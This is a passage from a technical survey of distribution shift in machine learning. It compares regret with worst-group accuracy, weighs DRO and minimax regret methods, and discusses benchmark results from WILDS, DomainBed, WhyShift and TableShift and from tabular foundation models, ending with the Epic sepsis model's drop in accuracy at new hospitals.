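If the model predicts a negative outcome, it is wrong on mp₂ of the second target. The best label is wrong on only m(1 − p₂), so the regret is the difference, m(2p₂ − 1).

With m = 0.2, p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.9, these regrets are 0.08 and 0.16:

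| Label for the region | Regret in the first target | Regret in the second target | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Negative | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

No fixed label brings the worst-case regret below 8 points. Choosing the label at random, with a two-thirds chance of positive, would make the regret 5.3 points in both targets, and no other probability gives a lower worst case. An extra column that separates the two kinds of case would help, but more source data would not.

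A Y|X-shift has this effect on accuracy only if the probability crosses one half, as it does here but not in the lending example. For other losses, changes that don't cross one half matter too. If the lender uses predicted probabilities to set interest rates, a forecast that 10% of returning customers will default is too low when 20% do. Its average squared error on those customers is 0.01 higher than the best forecast's, although the best yes-or-no prediction hasn't changed.

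### Minimizing the worst loss or the worst regret

DRO chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows that this model can have needlessly high regret if some targets are noisier than others. The following invented example has one noisy group and one predictable group.

| | Error in noisy group | Error in predictable group | Worst error | Worst regret |
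| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | 0.40 | 0.05 | | |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

DRO selects model A because its worst-group error is lower. A makes 5 fewer errors than B per hundred people in the noisy group and 24 more per hundred in the predictable group. B is within 5 percentage points of the best possible error in both groups.

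Agarwal and Zhang prove their point with an even simpler case. One target always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate the mean under squared loss, choosing only between 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Loss in constant target | Loss in random target | Worst loss | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

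The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a reasonable compromise. But the randomness of the second target adds 0.25 to the loss on that target, whether the estimate is 0.3 or 0.6. This makes the second target the worst case for both estimates. DRO therefore picks 0.6, which is slightly better than 0.3 on the second target and far worse on the first.

Their alternative, minimax regret optimization (MRO), solves

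min over f in F of max over Q in U of Regret_Q(f)

Subtracting the best loss for each target removes the loss due to noise, which no model can avoid. A training method has no data from an unseen target with which to estimate that best loss, so Agarwal and Zhang assume that every target is a reweighting of the source data in which no example counts more than B times as much as before. For each candidate set of weights, the method can fit the best model to the reweighted source data and subtract its loss. Training alternates between finding the weights with the largest regret and adjusting the model to reduce that regret.

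They prove that, under standard conditions, the worst-case regret of the resulting model exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most a term of order B/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The guarantee doesn't cover targets with inputs that never occur in the source, since no reweighting of the source can produce them. The lowest achievable value may also be high, as it is when a Y|X-shift changes the best label for many people.

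MRO isn't always the better choice. Agarwal and Zhang give a counterexample with three models.

| Model | Loss in first target | Loss in second target | Worst loss | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Just over 0.5 | 0.4 | Just over 0.5 | Just over 0.5 |

MRO picks model 2 because its worst regret is slightly lower, even though its loss in the second target is 0.9. DRO picks model 3, which is arguably the right choice. The problem with MRO here is that regret in the first target is measured against model 1, which is perfect there but useless in the second target, and no acceptable compromise can match it. This can happen in practice if the best model for a target has merely overfitted to it.

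A related result comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent uses rewards to learn a policy for choosing actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy is near-optimal under every possible shift if and only if it approximately minimizes worst-case expected regret. This equivalence can hold only if some policy is near-optimal in every environment. In the earlier example with two targets, no single label is near-optimal in both, so minimizing worst-case regret would yield a compromise rather than a robust model.

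Subtracting the best loss may also leave some noise. In *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, Londschien (2026) considers environments where the inputs vary more. If a sensor at one site is less precise, the loss will rise more for a model that relies heavily on it than for one that relies on it less. Subtracting the same amount from both losses doesn't remove this difference.

Londschien instead splits a model's mean squared error in each environment into a part due to shift and a part due to noise. If predictions at a site are too high by 3 on average and their errors have a variance of 4, the mean squared error is 3² + 4 = 13, with 9 due to shift and 4 due to noise. The proposed method gives extra weight to environments where the shift part is large, but only averages the noise part. It therefore avoids favouring a site just because its data are noisy, but it requires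 a linear model and assumptions about how the shifts arise.

### WILDS gaps as approximate regret

The mixed-to-test baseline in WILDS roughly estimates the best possible performance on a target. In RxRx1, where the task is to recognise genetic treatments from images of cells, a model trained on the source was 29.9% accurate and one trained on mixed data was 39.8%. Their error rates were 70.1% and 60.2%, so relative regret is about 0.701/0.602 − 1, or 16%. The next table shows the same calculation for the other datasets with a suitable baseline, treating 100 minus the score as the error.

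| Dataset | Source training | Mixed training | Approximate regret (points) | Approximate relative regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon17, nine slides | 71.0 | 82.9 | 11.9 | 70% |
| GlobalWheat | 49.6 | 63.3 | 13.7 | 37% |
| FMoW, worst region | 32.3 | 48.6 | 16.3 | 32% |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 39.8 | 9.9 | 16% |

FMoW has the largest regret in points, but Camelyon17 has the largest relative regret, so Camelyon17 is where better training could remove the largest share of errors.

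The RxRx1 figure is probably an underestimate, because the mixed model had to fit the source as well as the target, and only 14 of its 33 batches of training images came from the target. However, Koh and colleagues trained the mixed model on images of one place in each target well of cells and tested it on images of another place in the same wells. The model may have used features specific to those wells, which would raise the figure but would not help with new wells.

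On RxRx1, accuracy falls by 6.0 points from 35.9% on the source batches. This raw drop is smaller than the estimated regret. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the mix of cell types. The target contains slightly fewer cells of the type on which the models do worst, so it is a little easier than the source.

Koh and colleagues published GlobalWheat results for each of 21 imaging sessions in the target, so worst-case regret can be approximated as well. The table shows four of these sessions.

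| Session | Source training | Mixed training | Approximate regret (points) | Approximate relative regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terraref 2, US | 16.0 | 34.7 | 18.7 | 29% |
| Terraref 1, US | 17.9 | 48.9 | 31.0 | 61% |
| KSU 3, US | 48.9 | 73.3 | 24.4 | 91% |
| Usask 1, Canada | 77.1 | 78.3 | 1.2 | 6% |

The worst session is Terraref 2 by accuracy, Terraref 1 by regret and KSU 3 by relative regret. The Terraref photos have strong contrast, and leaves hide some of the wheat heads, so these sessions remained difficult even with mixed training. At KSU 3, mixed training removed nearly half of the source model's error. Someone who looked only at accuracy would focus on Terraref 2, where better photos might help more than a better training method.

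### The case for worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a better measure than regret when a model must meet an absolute standard. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient just as much even if every other model would have made the same mistake. If a hospital requires a system to be right for 80% of patients, it should reject the readmission model at North, where regret is zero, and could accept it at West, where regret is 8 points.

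Focusing on regret could excuse poor performance in the New York police data. At a threshold where the model found 60% of all weapons, Koh and colleagues report that 7.5% of the pedestrians it flagged in the Bronx had a weapon, compared with 22.4% in Manhattan. A model trained only on Bronx stops did no better in the Bronx, at 7.4%. Judged by regret, the original model did about as well there as it could. But the researchers measured the share of flagged pedestrians who had weapons because US constitutional law requires reasonable suspicion for a stop, and that requirement is no weaker where weapons are harder to predict.

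Unequal treatment can also be unacceptable when its cause is unknown. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues used group DRO to balance errors on toxic and harmless comments. The model still misclassified 27.8% of harmless comments that mentioned Black people, compared with 7.4% of those that mentioned Christians. They couldn't determine how much of this difference better training would remove. Comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train a separate reference model, and people may disagree more often about how to label them. A website that used the model to remove comments would treat its users unequally whatever the cause.

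These arguments concern whether a system is good enough to use. They don't support choosing model A over model B in the two-group example, where A does slightly better on the worst group but much worse on the other. A developer can reasonably use worst-group accuracy to decide whether to deploy a system, and use regret to decide what to change if it isn't good enough. If regret is high, more target data or a different training method may help. If accuracy and regret are both low, the developer may need new variables or better labels, or may do better not to use a model at all.

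Both measures may miss harm if the loss does not reflect how people use the predictions. In *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) describe an emergency room that doesn't have enough of a treatment for everyone. One type of patient has unpredictable outcomes but almost never needs the treatment. Another type is easier to predict but varies widely in need. A search for the shift with the lowest accuracy would pick a day with many patients of the first type, when nearly any allocation is fine because hardly anyone needs the treatment. A day with many patients of the second type is more dangerous, because small prediction errors then send the treatment to the wrong people.

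Ren and colleagues therefore measure regret in terms of decisions, by comparing the benefit of the chosen allocation with the benefit of the best allocation if the outcomes had been known in advance. This standard is stricter than the best model in a class, since no real model can foresee every outcome. On real data, the worst shifts they found with one measure often differed considerably from those found with another.

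### Practical problems with regret

Measuring accuracy in a new place requires relatively few labels. With 400 labelled records, a developer can estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about 4 points. Measuring regret also requires a good reference model, which may take many thousands of labelled records from that place to train. A developer who has that many can often deploy the reference model itself. Regret is therefore more useful for comparing methods on a benchmark than for checking a system before launch.

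If the reference model is trained on too little data, the estimate of regret will be too low and can even be negative. The estimate was negative for the police data, where training only on stops of Black pedestrians gave slightly worse results for that group than training on everyone. True regret can't be negative if the reference is the best model in a class that includes the model under test.

Regret also depends on the model class. The near-zero regret in the Bronx applies to logistic regression on details that officers could observe before the stop and recorded on a form afterwards. A more flexible model, or one with more inputs, might have done better, and the same predictions would then have had higher regret. Regrets from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same inputs and similar models, and tuned them with similar effort.

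A lower bound on regret is sometimes much easier to obtain. If any model in the class does better on the target than the model being evaluated, regret is at least as large as the difference. For Puerto Rico, the rule that predicts a low income for everyone gave such a bound, and calculating its accuracy required only the share of people with high incomes. A lower bound can show that a model's regret is high but never that it is low.

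### Unstable scores for the worst domain

Scores for the worst group or domain are often computed from little data. In one GlobalWheat session with 8 test images, accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across three training runs. Most of its images contained no wheat heads, and the scoring rule gives such an image either 0% or 100%. On CivilComments, the standard deviation across five runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy.

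Differences between methods can easily be smaller than this variation. When Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on FMoW, its accuracy in the worst region averaged 31.5% over five runs, compared with 30.7% for ERM. The standard deviation for ERM was 1.9 points, more than twice the difference. The evidence for an improvement in overall accuracy is much stronger, since LADDER averaged 50.2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and ERM averaged 46.7% with a standard deviation of 1.0. On iWildCam, they found the scores for the worst camera location "nearly degenerate" and reported an average over the 35 locations with at least 50 photos.

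Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low because it is the lowest of many noisy scores, and more training runs would not fix this. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on each of 16 groups. With 500 test examples per group, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 77% on average. With 50 per group, it will be about 70%. A benchmark with more or smaller groups will therefore show lower worst-group accuracy even for a model that is equally accurate on every group. Worst-case regret tends to be too high for the same reason.

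The official score for Amazon is less extreme, since it uses the reviewer at the 10th percentile instead of the worst one. Each reviewer has 75 test reviews, so accuracy would vary somewhat by chance even if the model were equally good for everyone. Koh and colleagues calculated that this alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, compared with an average of 71.9%. The actual score was 53.8%, so chance explains about 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap, and the rest reflects real differences in accuracy between reviewers.

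The same bias can affect training. Londschien notes that an environment's squared average error is overestimated by the environment's noise variance divided by its number of examples. A method that concentrates on the worst environments may therefore pick small, noisy ones that have hardly shifted.

One remedy is to identify the worst group with half of the test data and score it with the other half, so that chance errors in the first half don't bias the score. Another is to make the groups larger, as Koh and colleagues did in CivilComments by combining some identities so that each group had at least 500 toxic and 500 harmless test comments. Larger groups give more stable scores but can hide failures. The group "other religions", for example, combines comments about Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists, and a model that does badly on comments about Hindus could still score well on the group.

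## Whether rankings of robustness methods carry over between shifts

Developers and researchers use benchmark scores to choose training methods for shifts that the benchmark does not contain. This works only if a method that beats ERM on the tested shifts also beats it on others. If the ranking of methods changes between shifts, a win on a benchmark is weak evidence that the method will do well in the next deployment, however precisely the researchers measured it.

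The ranking of methods can change between shifts for two reasons. The methods may be about equally good, so that chance decides which one comes first. Or a method may help under some shifts and hurt under others. In the second case, a developer who knew what kind of shift to expect could still choose well.

### Three robustness methods on WILDS

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three robustness methods. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features. IRM penalises features whose best linear classifier differs between domains, and Group DRO gives the most weight to the domain or group with the highest loss. The table uses the same scoring rules as the earlier WILDS results.

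| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat (slightly different test set) | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
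| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Outside CivilComments, the only score higher than ERM's was CORAL's on iWildCam, by 1.8 points. IRM came second on CivilComments but last on six of the other eight datasets where Koh and colleagues tried it. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but relative to ERM, IRM's 22-point loss on RxRx1 and Group DRO's 14-point gain on CivilComments are too large to be chance.

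CivilComments suits Group DRO because the group on which ERM does worst is a minority labeled in the training data, and the test measures accuracy on that same group. Giving that group's comments more weight in training can therefore help directly. Suppose 100 training comments share an ambiguous wording, and 30 of them are toxic. ERM classifies all 100 as harmless and misses the 30 toxic ones. If each toxic comment counts three times, the toxic comments outweigh the harmless ones by 90 to 70, and the model flags all 100. It now makes 70 errors instead of 30, but none on toxic comments. Over many such wordings, a suitable weight can balance the errors of the two groups.

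CORAL and IRM both improved performance on CivilComments, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to how they implemented the methods, which showed the model minority comments more often, rather than to the penalties that define the two methods.

On Camelyon17, Group DRO concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss, but no weighting of the training hospitals reproduces the stains of the test hospital, which is a new one. The new hospital therefore lies outside Group DRO's ambiguity set, whereas the worst group in CivilComments lies inside it.

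### DomainBed and careful tuning

Researchers had doubts about robustness methods before WILDS appeared. They had published dozens of methods for domain generalization but tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different rules for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed to compare the methods under equal conditions. They ran nine methods, including ERM, on seven image datasets, with 20 random settings for each method and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

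"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" found that no method's average accuracy exceeded that of empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one point. Its version of ERM also beat the best published result on the four datasets where it compared them, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. The paper attributes this to a larger network, data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. It does not claim to refute earlier papers, since the competing methods might improve with the same changes.

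The rule for choosing settings also mattered. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried choosing them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, on a training domain left out of training, and on the target itself. They do not consider the last rule valid for benchmarking, because a developer facing an unknown target could not use it. The table compares ERM with IRM under each rule.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets |
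| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out data from training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| A left-out training domain | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Target | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM's large gain over ERM on Colored MNIST depended on both the shift and information about the target. The dataset comes from the paper that introduced IRM, and it is the only one of the seven where the domain clearly changes the relation between image and label. IRM scored 11.7 points higher than ERM there, but only with settings chosen on the target. Choosing settings on held-out source data favours models that use colour, because colour still predicts the label in the source. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM, even with settings chosen on the target.

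Rankings also changed among the other datasets. With settings chosen on held-out source data, DANN, the method that makes features from different domains look alike, came first on VLCS, 1.3 points above ERM. It came last on Office-Home, which mixes photos with drawings and other images of household objects, scoring 2.1 points below ERM. Both differences are about three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, although three repetitions give only a rough estimate of that error.

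Even the ranking of model-selection rules differed between benchmarks. In DomainBed, selecting models on held-out data from the training domains gave better results than selecting them on a left-out domain. On WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that a validation set from separate domains worked as well as one from the training domains, or better. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. WILDS datasets tend to have many domains, while DomainBed's have a few that can differ as much as cartoons and photos.

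### Gains that depend on the kind of subpopulation shift

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case that methods differ by more than chance. It compares 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using over 10,000 trained models, and sorts the datasets by their main kind of subpopulation shift.

In one experiment, they split each network into the part that computes features and the final classifier, then trained one or the other on data in which every group, or every class where they had no group labels, was equally common. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

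| Kind of shift | Example | Balanced data for the classifier | Balanced data for the features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious correlation | Most blond people in the training photos are women | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | Few patients in the training data have the disease | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Few training examples come from one group of people | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Unseen attribute | A test group is missing from the training data | −0.4 | −0.4 |

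Balancing during training helps a great deal under class imbalance, where a label is rare, and spurious correlation, where a shortcut is common, but not at all under attribute imbalance or for unseen attributes. In the first two cases, the network's features usually contain the necessary information, and the classifier only has to weight it differently. Balancing cannot help a group with no training examples. The published robustness methods followed the same pattern, with consistent gains in the first two cases, little gain under attribute imbalance and none for unseen attributes.

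An average over datasets can hide changes in ranking. Without group labels, Group DRO had a mean worst-group accuracy of 64.5% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ERM. But CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, accounts for 60% of the difference, because Group DRO scored 74.7% there and ERM 41.7%. Over the other 11 datasets, the average gain is 2.0 points. On NICO++, a collection of photos with some groups missing from training, Group DRO scored lower than ERM, at 31.1% compared with 35.0%.

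These figures come from the hardest and most realistic version of the experiment, in which the researchers had no group labels for training or for choosing settings. Methods that need groups then treat each class as a group. On CivilComments, Group DRO reached 61.5% in this version and ERM reached 63.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. Group DRO's success in WILDS therefore does not extend to websites that have the same comments but no record of which demographic groups each one mentions.

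Yang and colleagues also measured how much results depend on the rule for choosing when to stop training. On six datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best available stopping point. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. The 13-point difference between the two rules is about twice the 6.3 points that separate ERM from the best method in their main comparison. A researcher who applied the better rule only to a new method could therefore make it rank first even if the method itself was no improvement.

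The choice of score can reverse a ranking too. On some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. In medical diagnosis, a method that finds more cases in a neglected group may also raise more false alarms.

### Rankings and accuracy drops in tabular data

In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of their 22 methods changed considerably across the seven selected settings, and also between target states when the task and source stayed the same. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive in six of the seven settings. Their accuracy fell about as much as that of other methods, but they did well on the target because they had fitted the source better. Liu and colleagues built the methods that rebalance the data or enforce fairness on top of XGBoost, and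 these scored about the same as XGBoost itself.

The DRO methods did well in three settings: taxi rides in Bogotá, recent moves in Hawaii, and the synthetic shift from younger to older Californians. They did worse in the others, and their accuracy varied widely with their configuration. The type of shift doesn't explain where they succeeded. Y|X-shifts caused most or all of the drop in Bogotá and Hawaii but none of it in California, and they also caused most of the drop in Puerto Rico, where DRO did poorly. Liu and colleagues are right that researchers need to know what changed, but a developer can't predict whether DRO will help just by knowing whether a shift is an X-shift or a Y|X-shift.

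Gardner and colleagues found in TableShift that robustness methods can narrow the gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but reduce ID accuracy in doing so. A model with a narrower gap can be less accurate on both distributions. For example, if ordinary training gives 85% ID and 75% OOD, and a robust method gives 78% and 74%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. The choice of methods did reflect the shifts to some extent. TableShift included a version of Group DRO with outcomes as the groups, which is a sensible way to prepare for a change in how often each outcome occurs.

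### Why the choice of ambiguity set matters less than the model

In the August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the WhyShift team found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. They traced this partly to details that researchers tend to overlook. Performance depended more on the model class, such as a tree ensemble or a neural network, and on how researchers chose the settings than on the ambiguity set or its size.

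Namkoong described an earlier stage of this analysis in his talk. The team trained about 10,000 DRO models and estimated how target accuracy depended on the model class, the ambiguity set, the share of the drop due to Y|X-shift and the selection rule. The model class mattered most, and trees performed far better than the other classes. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent between income and insurance prediction. DRO was unreliable even when the team scored it on the worst target state, a measure closer to its purpose than average accuracy.

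A common version, CVaR-DRO, shows what can go wrong. Its ambiguity set contains every reweighting of the source in which no example counts more than 1/α times as much as before. The worst case then has a simple form:

max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ] = average loss on the share α of training examples with the highest loss

Suppose α is 10% and a model misclassifies 80 of 1,000 training records. Those 80 then make up most of the 100 records that count towards the training loss. If many of them have wrong labels, or describe people whose outcomes the columns can't predict, training concentrates on cases that no model should fit. A real target state has a different mix of people, but it doesn't consist mainly of people the source model misclassifies.

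Namkoong reported this kind of mismatch for the census data. The worst-case distribution that DRO derived from California did not resemble the real target states. His team also trained two tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from another version of DRO. This improved accuracy in the worst of 50 target states, but overall accuracy on the targets fell so much that few developers would accept the tradeoff.

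*DORO* (2021) makes DRO less sensitive to outliers by ignoring a small share of the examples with the highest losses. On CivilComments, this raised the worst-group accuracy of CVaR-DRO from 63.9% to 68.0% and slightly improved average accuracy. But two of the five DRO versions in WhyShift had a similar safeguard, so outliers alone do not explain DRO's mixed results there.

Another remedy is a narrower ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), which Namkoong co-wrote, proposes marginal DRO. This method protects against changes in the mix of inputs but not against arbitrary changes in the outcomes that go with them. In one test, the researchers trained models on 1,500 red wines to predict wine quality, then tested them on white wines. Marginal DRO had a lower worst-case loss than both ERM and ordinary DRO at every worst-case group size they considered.

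Namkoong's team later tried to build ambiguity sets from observed shifts. For the shift from Nebraska to Louisiana, they let the method vary only selected columns and the outcome. Income was a natural choice because its relation to insurance coverage had changed most. Performance varied a lot with the columns they selected, which suggests that a well-chosen set can help. But choosing well requires some knowledge of the target, and a developer with that knowledge could also use it in simpler ways, such as adding a missing variable.

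### Whether the comparisons were fair

Defenders of robustness methods can object that the benchmarks mostly tested them on problems they were not designed for, and Koh and colleagues make the same point. Researchers developed CORAL for cases where unlabelled target data are available during training, and Group DRO for subpopulation shifts, but most WILDS datasets test models on domains that never appear in training. Koh and colleagues were also hopeful about future methods, because WILDS has more training domains than earlier datasets and provides additional information about them that those methods could use.

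The objection is even stronger for Group DRO in WhyShift. Liu and colleagues used sex as the group label for the census tasks and the hour of the day for the traffic tasks. Men and women make up similar shares of the population in California and Puerto Rico, so a method that guards against a change in those shares can't help much. Its failure there is evidence against grouping by sex, but little evidence of how Group DRO would perform with groups that matter for the shift.

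The base models also differed. Liu and colleagues ran DRO on neural networks but built the rebalancing and fairness methods on XGBoost, which usually does better on tabular data. A comparison between DRO and XGBoost therefore does not separate the effect of the training objective from that of the model. The proper baseline for a DRO neural network is the same network trained with ERM. Namkoong's later analysis partly addresses this problem by varying the model class within DRO.

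I think the objection succeeds as a defence of the methods, but it narrows what their successes can prove.

If Group DRO is worth testing only where the important groups are known and present in training, its gain on CivilComments supports using it only in those cases. A developer who expects to deploy a model in a new hospital or country can't rely on that result.

### Choosing a method for each shift

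If different methods suit different shifts, a developer might be able to predict the best method from the data. Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a model to make this prediction in *OOD-Chameleon*. They resampled existing datasets, such as CelebA (photos of celebrities) and CivilComments, to create many training sets with known degrees of label shift, covariate shift and spurious correlation. They ran five methods on each training set: ERM, Group DRO, two ways of balancing the group sizes, and an adjustment to the model's outputs. They counted a method as suitable if its worst-group error was within 5 points of the best method's.

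The selector uses only a short description of a training set, including its size and the degree of each imbalance, to recommend a method before anyone trains a model. On unseen datasets and shifts, its choices led to lower worst-group error than always using any one of the five methods. This is good evidence that the changes in ranking are partly predictable.

However, the experiment covers a limited range of shifts. Jiang and Teney define the degree of shift by comparing the training set with a test set in which all groups are equally common, so the selector can estimate the shift from imbalances in the training data. Those imbalances do not reveal the shift when the target is a new hospital or when an unrecorded variable changes. Jiang and Teney also mostly assume that the developer has labels for the attribute a model might use as a shortcut, and they expect the selector to work only for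 shifts similar to those it learned from.

### A recent method with gains on three datasets

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, tested what happens when a minority group becomes more important and also changes. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour, the minority is blond men, who wear glasses in all of the test photos but none of the training photos. In Colored MNIST, the researchers rotated the minority digits by 90 degrees. In CivilComments, the toxic training comments that mention Black people do not mention white people, but the test comments mention both.

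Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of only 34.8% on this version of CivilComments, and ERM reached 36.8% in a separate experiment. These scores are not comparable with the earlier 70.0% because the groups differ from those in WILDS. But Group DRO no longer had an advantage over ERM, so knowing which group is the minority did not help once the comments within that group had changed.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy for methods that train with few or no group labels. Bi-PG-DRO is the new method, and those listed between it and ERM are earlier methods that guess or learn the groups.

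| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 1.6 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| GIC | 25.7 | 47.1 | 54.2 |
| XRM | 68.8 | 51.4 | 25.9 |
| AGRO | 22.8 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| SSA | 70.0 | 58.6 | 27.4 |
| PG-DRO | 64.3 | 66.7 | 16.1 |
| Bi-PG-DRO | 71.7 | 76.7 | 68.2 |

Among the earlier methods, a different one does best on each of the three datasets. PG-DRO is the best of them on CelebA but the worst on CivilComments, where it scores about 20 points below ERM. The new method outperforms them on all three datasets.

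The advantage of Shen and colleagues' method depends on how it uses validation data. Most methods use these data to choose a few settings, but theirs also uses them to fit the network's features and to learn how to assign examples to groups. The validation data have group labels. In Colored MNIST they also include the rotated digits, so that test does not measure performance on an unseen change. CelebA is a stricter test because nobody in the training or validation photos wears glasses.

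A related experiment, in which all the training data had group labels, shows how much the ambiguity set contributed. Tuning Group DRO in the new way, without changing its ambiguity set, raised worst-group accuracy from 59.2% to 77.0% on CelebA and from 34.8% to 57.9% on CivilComments. Changing the set to protect against shifts within groups added up to 5.8 points on CelebA and made little difference on CivilComments. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the researchers used the validation data, much as Wang and colleagues found for tabular DRO. The new tuning also lowered average accuracy on CivilComments from 87.8% to about 79%.

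### Tabular foundation models

Since model class matters so much, a better general model might help more than a robust training method. Tabular foundation models are the obvious candidates. Developers pretrain these networks on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. The network then takes a new task's labelled records as context and predicts outcomes for other records without further training.

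*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks: repayment of home-equity credit, lead in children's blood, and voter turnout. It used default settings for every model, so none was tuned to the target. Average AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 after the shift, depending on the task. Pretraining on real rather than synthetic tables did not make the falls smaller.

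Loza and colleagues conclude that models with better ID performance tend to do better after a shift, as Gardner and colleagues had found for older models. In Loza and colleagues' credit task, however, two versions of the model TabICL had the best OOD scores despite middling ID scores. The ID ranking for that task is uncertain, because the models' AUCs ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74 and each was measured on only 278 people, which gives it a standard error of at least 0.03. The study also did not test tree ensembles or robust training methods, so it shows that foundation models lose accuracy under shift but not whether they lose less than the alternatives.

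*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares six methods on five datasets, and the table gives their worst-group scores. TabICL, MixturePFN and LoCalPFN are foundation models, and CatBoost is a tree ensemble.

| Method | Adult | Bank | Default | Shoppers | Taxi | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
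| Neural network with ERM | 45.3 | 42.0 | 28.5 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| CatBoost | 51.3 | 34.4 | 31.0 | 54.2 | 58.7 | 45.9 |
| TabICL | 51.2 | 40.4 | 31.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
| MixturePFN | 46.0 | 38.2 | 30.6 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 45.6 |
| LoCalPFN | 49.3 | 40.9 | 31.1 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 47.4 |
| CVaR-DRO | 49.0 | 38.7 | 34.6 | 51.3 | 54.5 | 45.6 |

Four different methods lead on the five datasets. Some of this variation is noise, since the neural network leads on Bank by 1.1 points but its score there has a standard deviation of 4.2. On average, TabICL scored 2.9 points higher than the ordinary neural network on the worst group and 1.4 points higher on the mean. CVaR-DRO scored 0.9 points higher than the network on the worst group but 3.0 points lower on the mean. Its best result was on Default, where it had the highest worst-group score of the six methods and the lowest mean.

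## How benchmark shifts compare with shifts in deployed systems

Benchmark designers choose which shifts to include, but a hospital or company that uses a model faces whatever shifts arise among its own patients or customers. Evidence about deployment is scarcer than evidence from benchmarks, and much of it comes from stored records rather than live systems. The best-documented case is a model that hospitals use to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs.

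### The Epic sepsis model at new hospitals

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic trains such models on data from a few hospitals, so nearly every customer runs the model in a new domain.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled studies by outside researchers in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of these studies, the AUC ranged across nine hospitals from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a wider range for outside tests, from 0.47 to 0.83.

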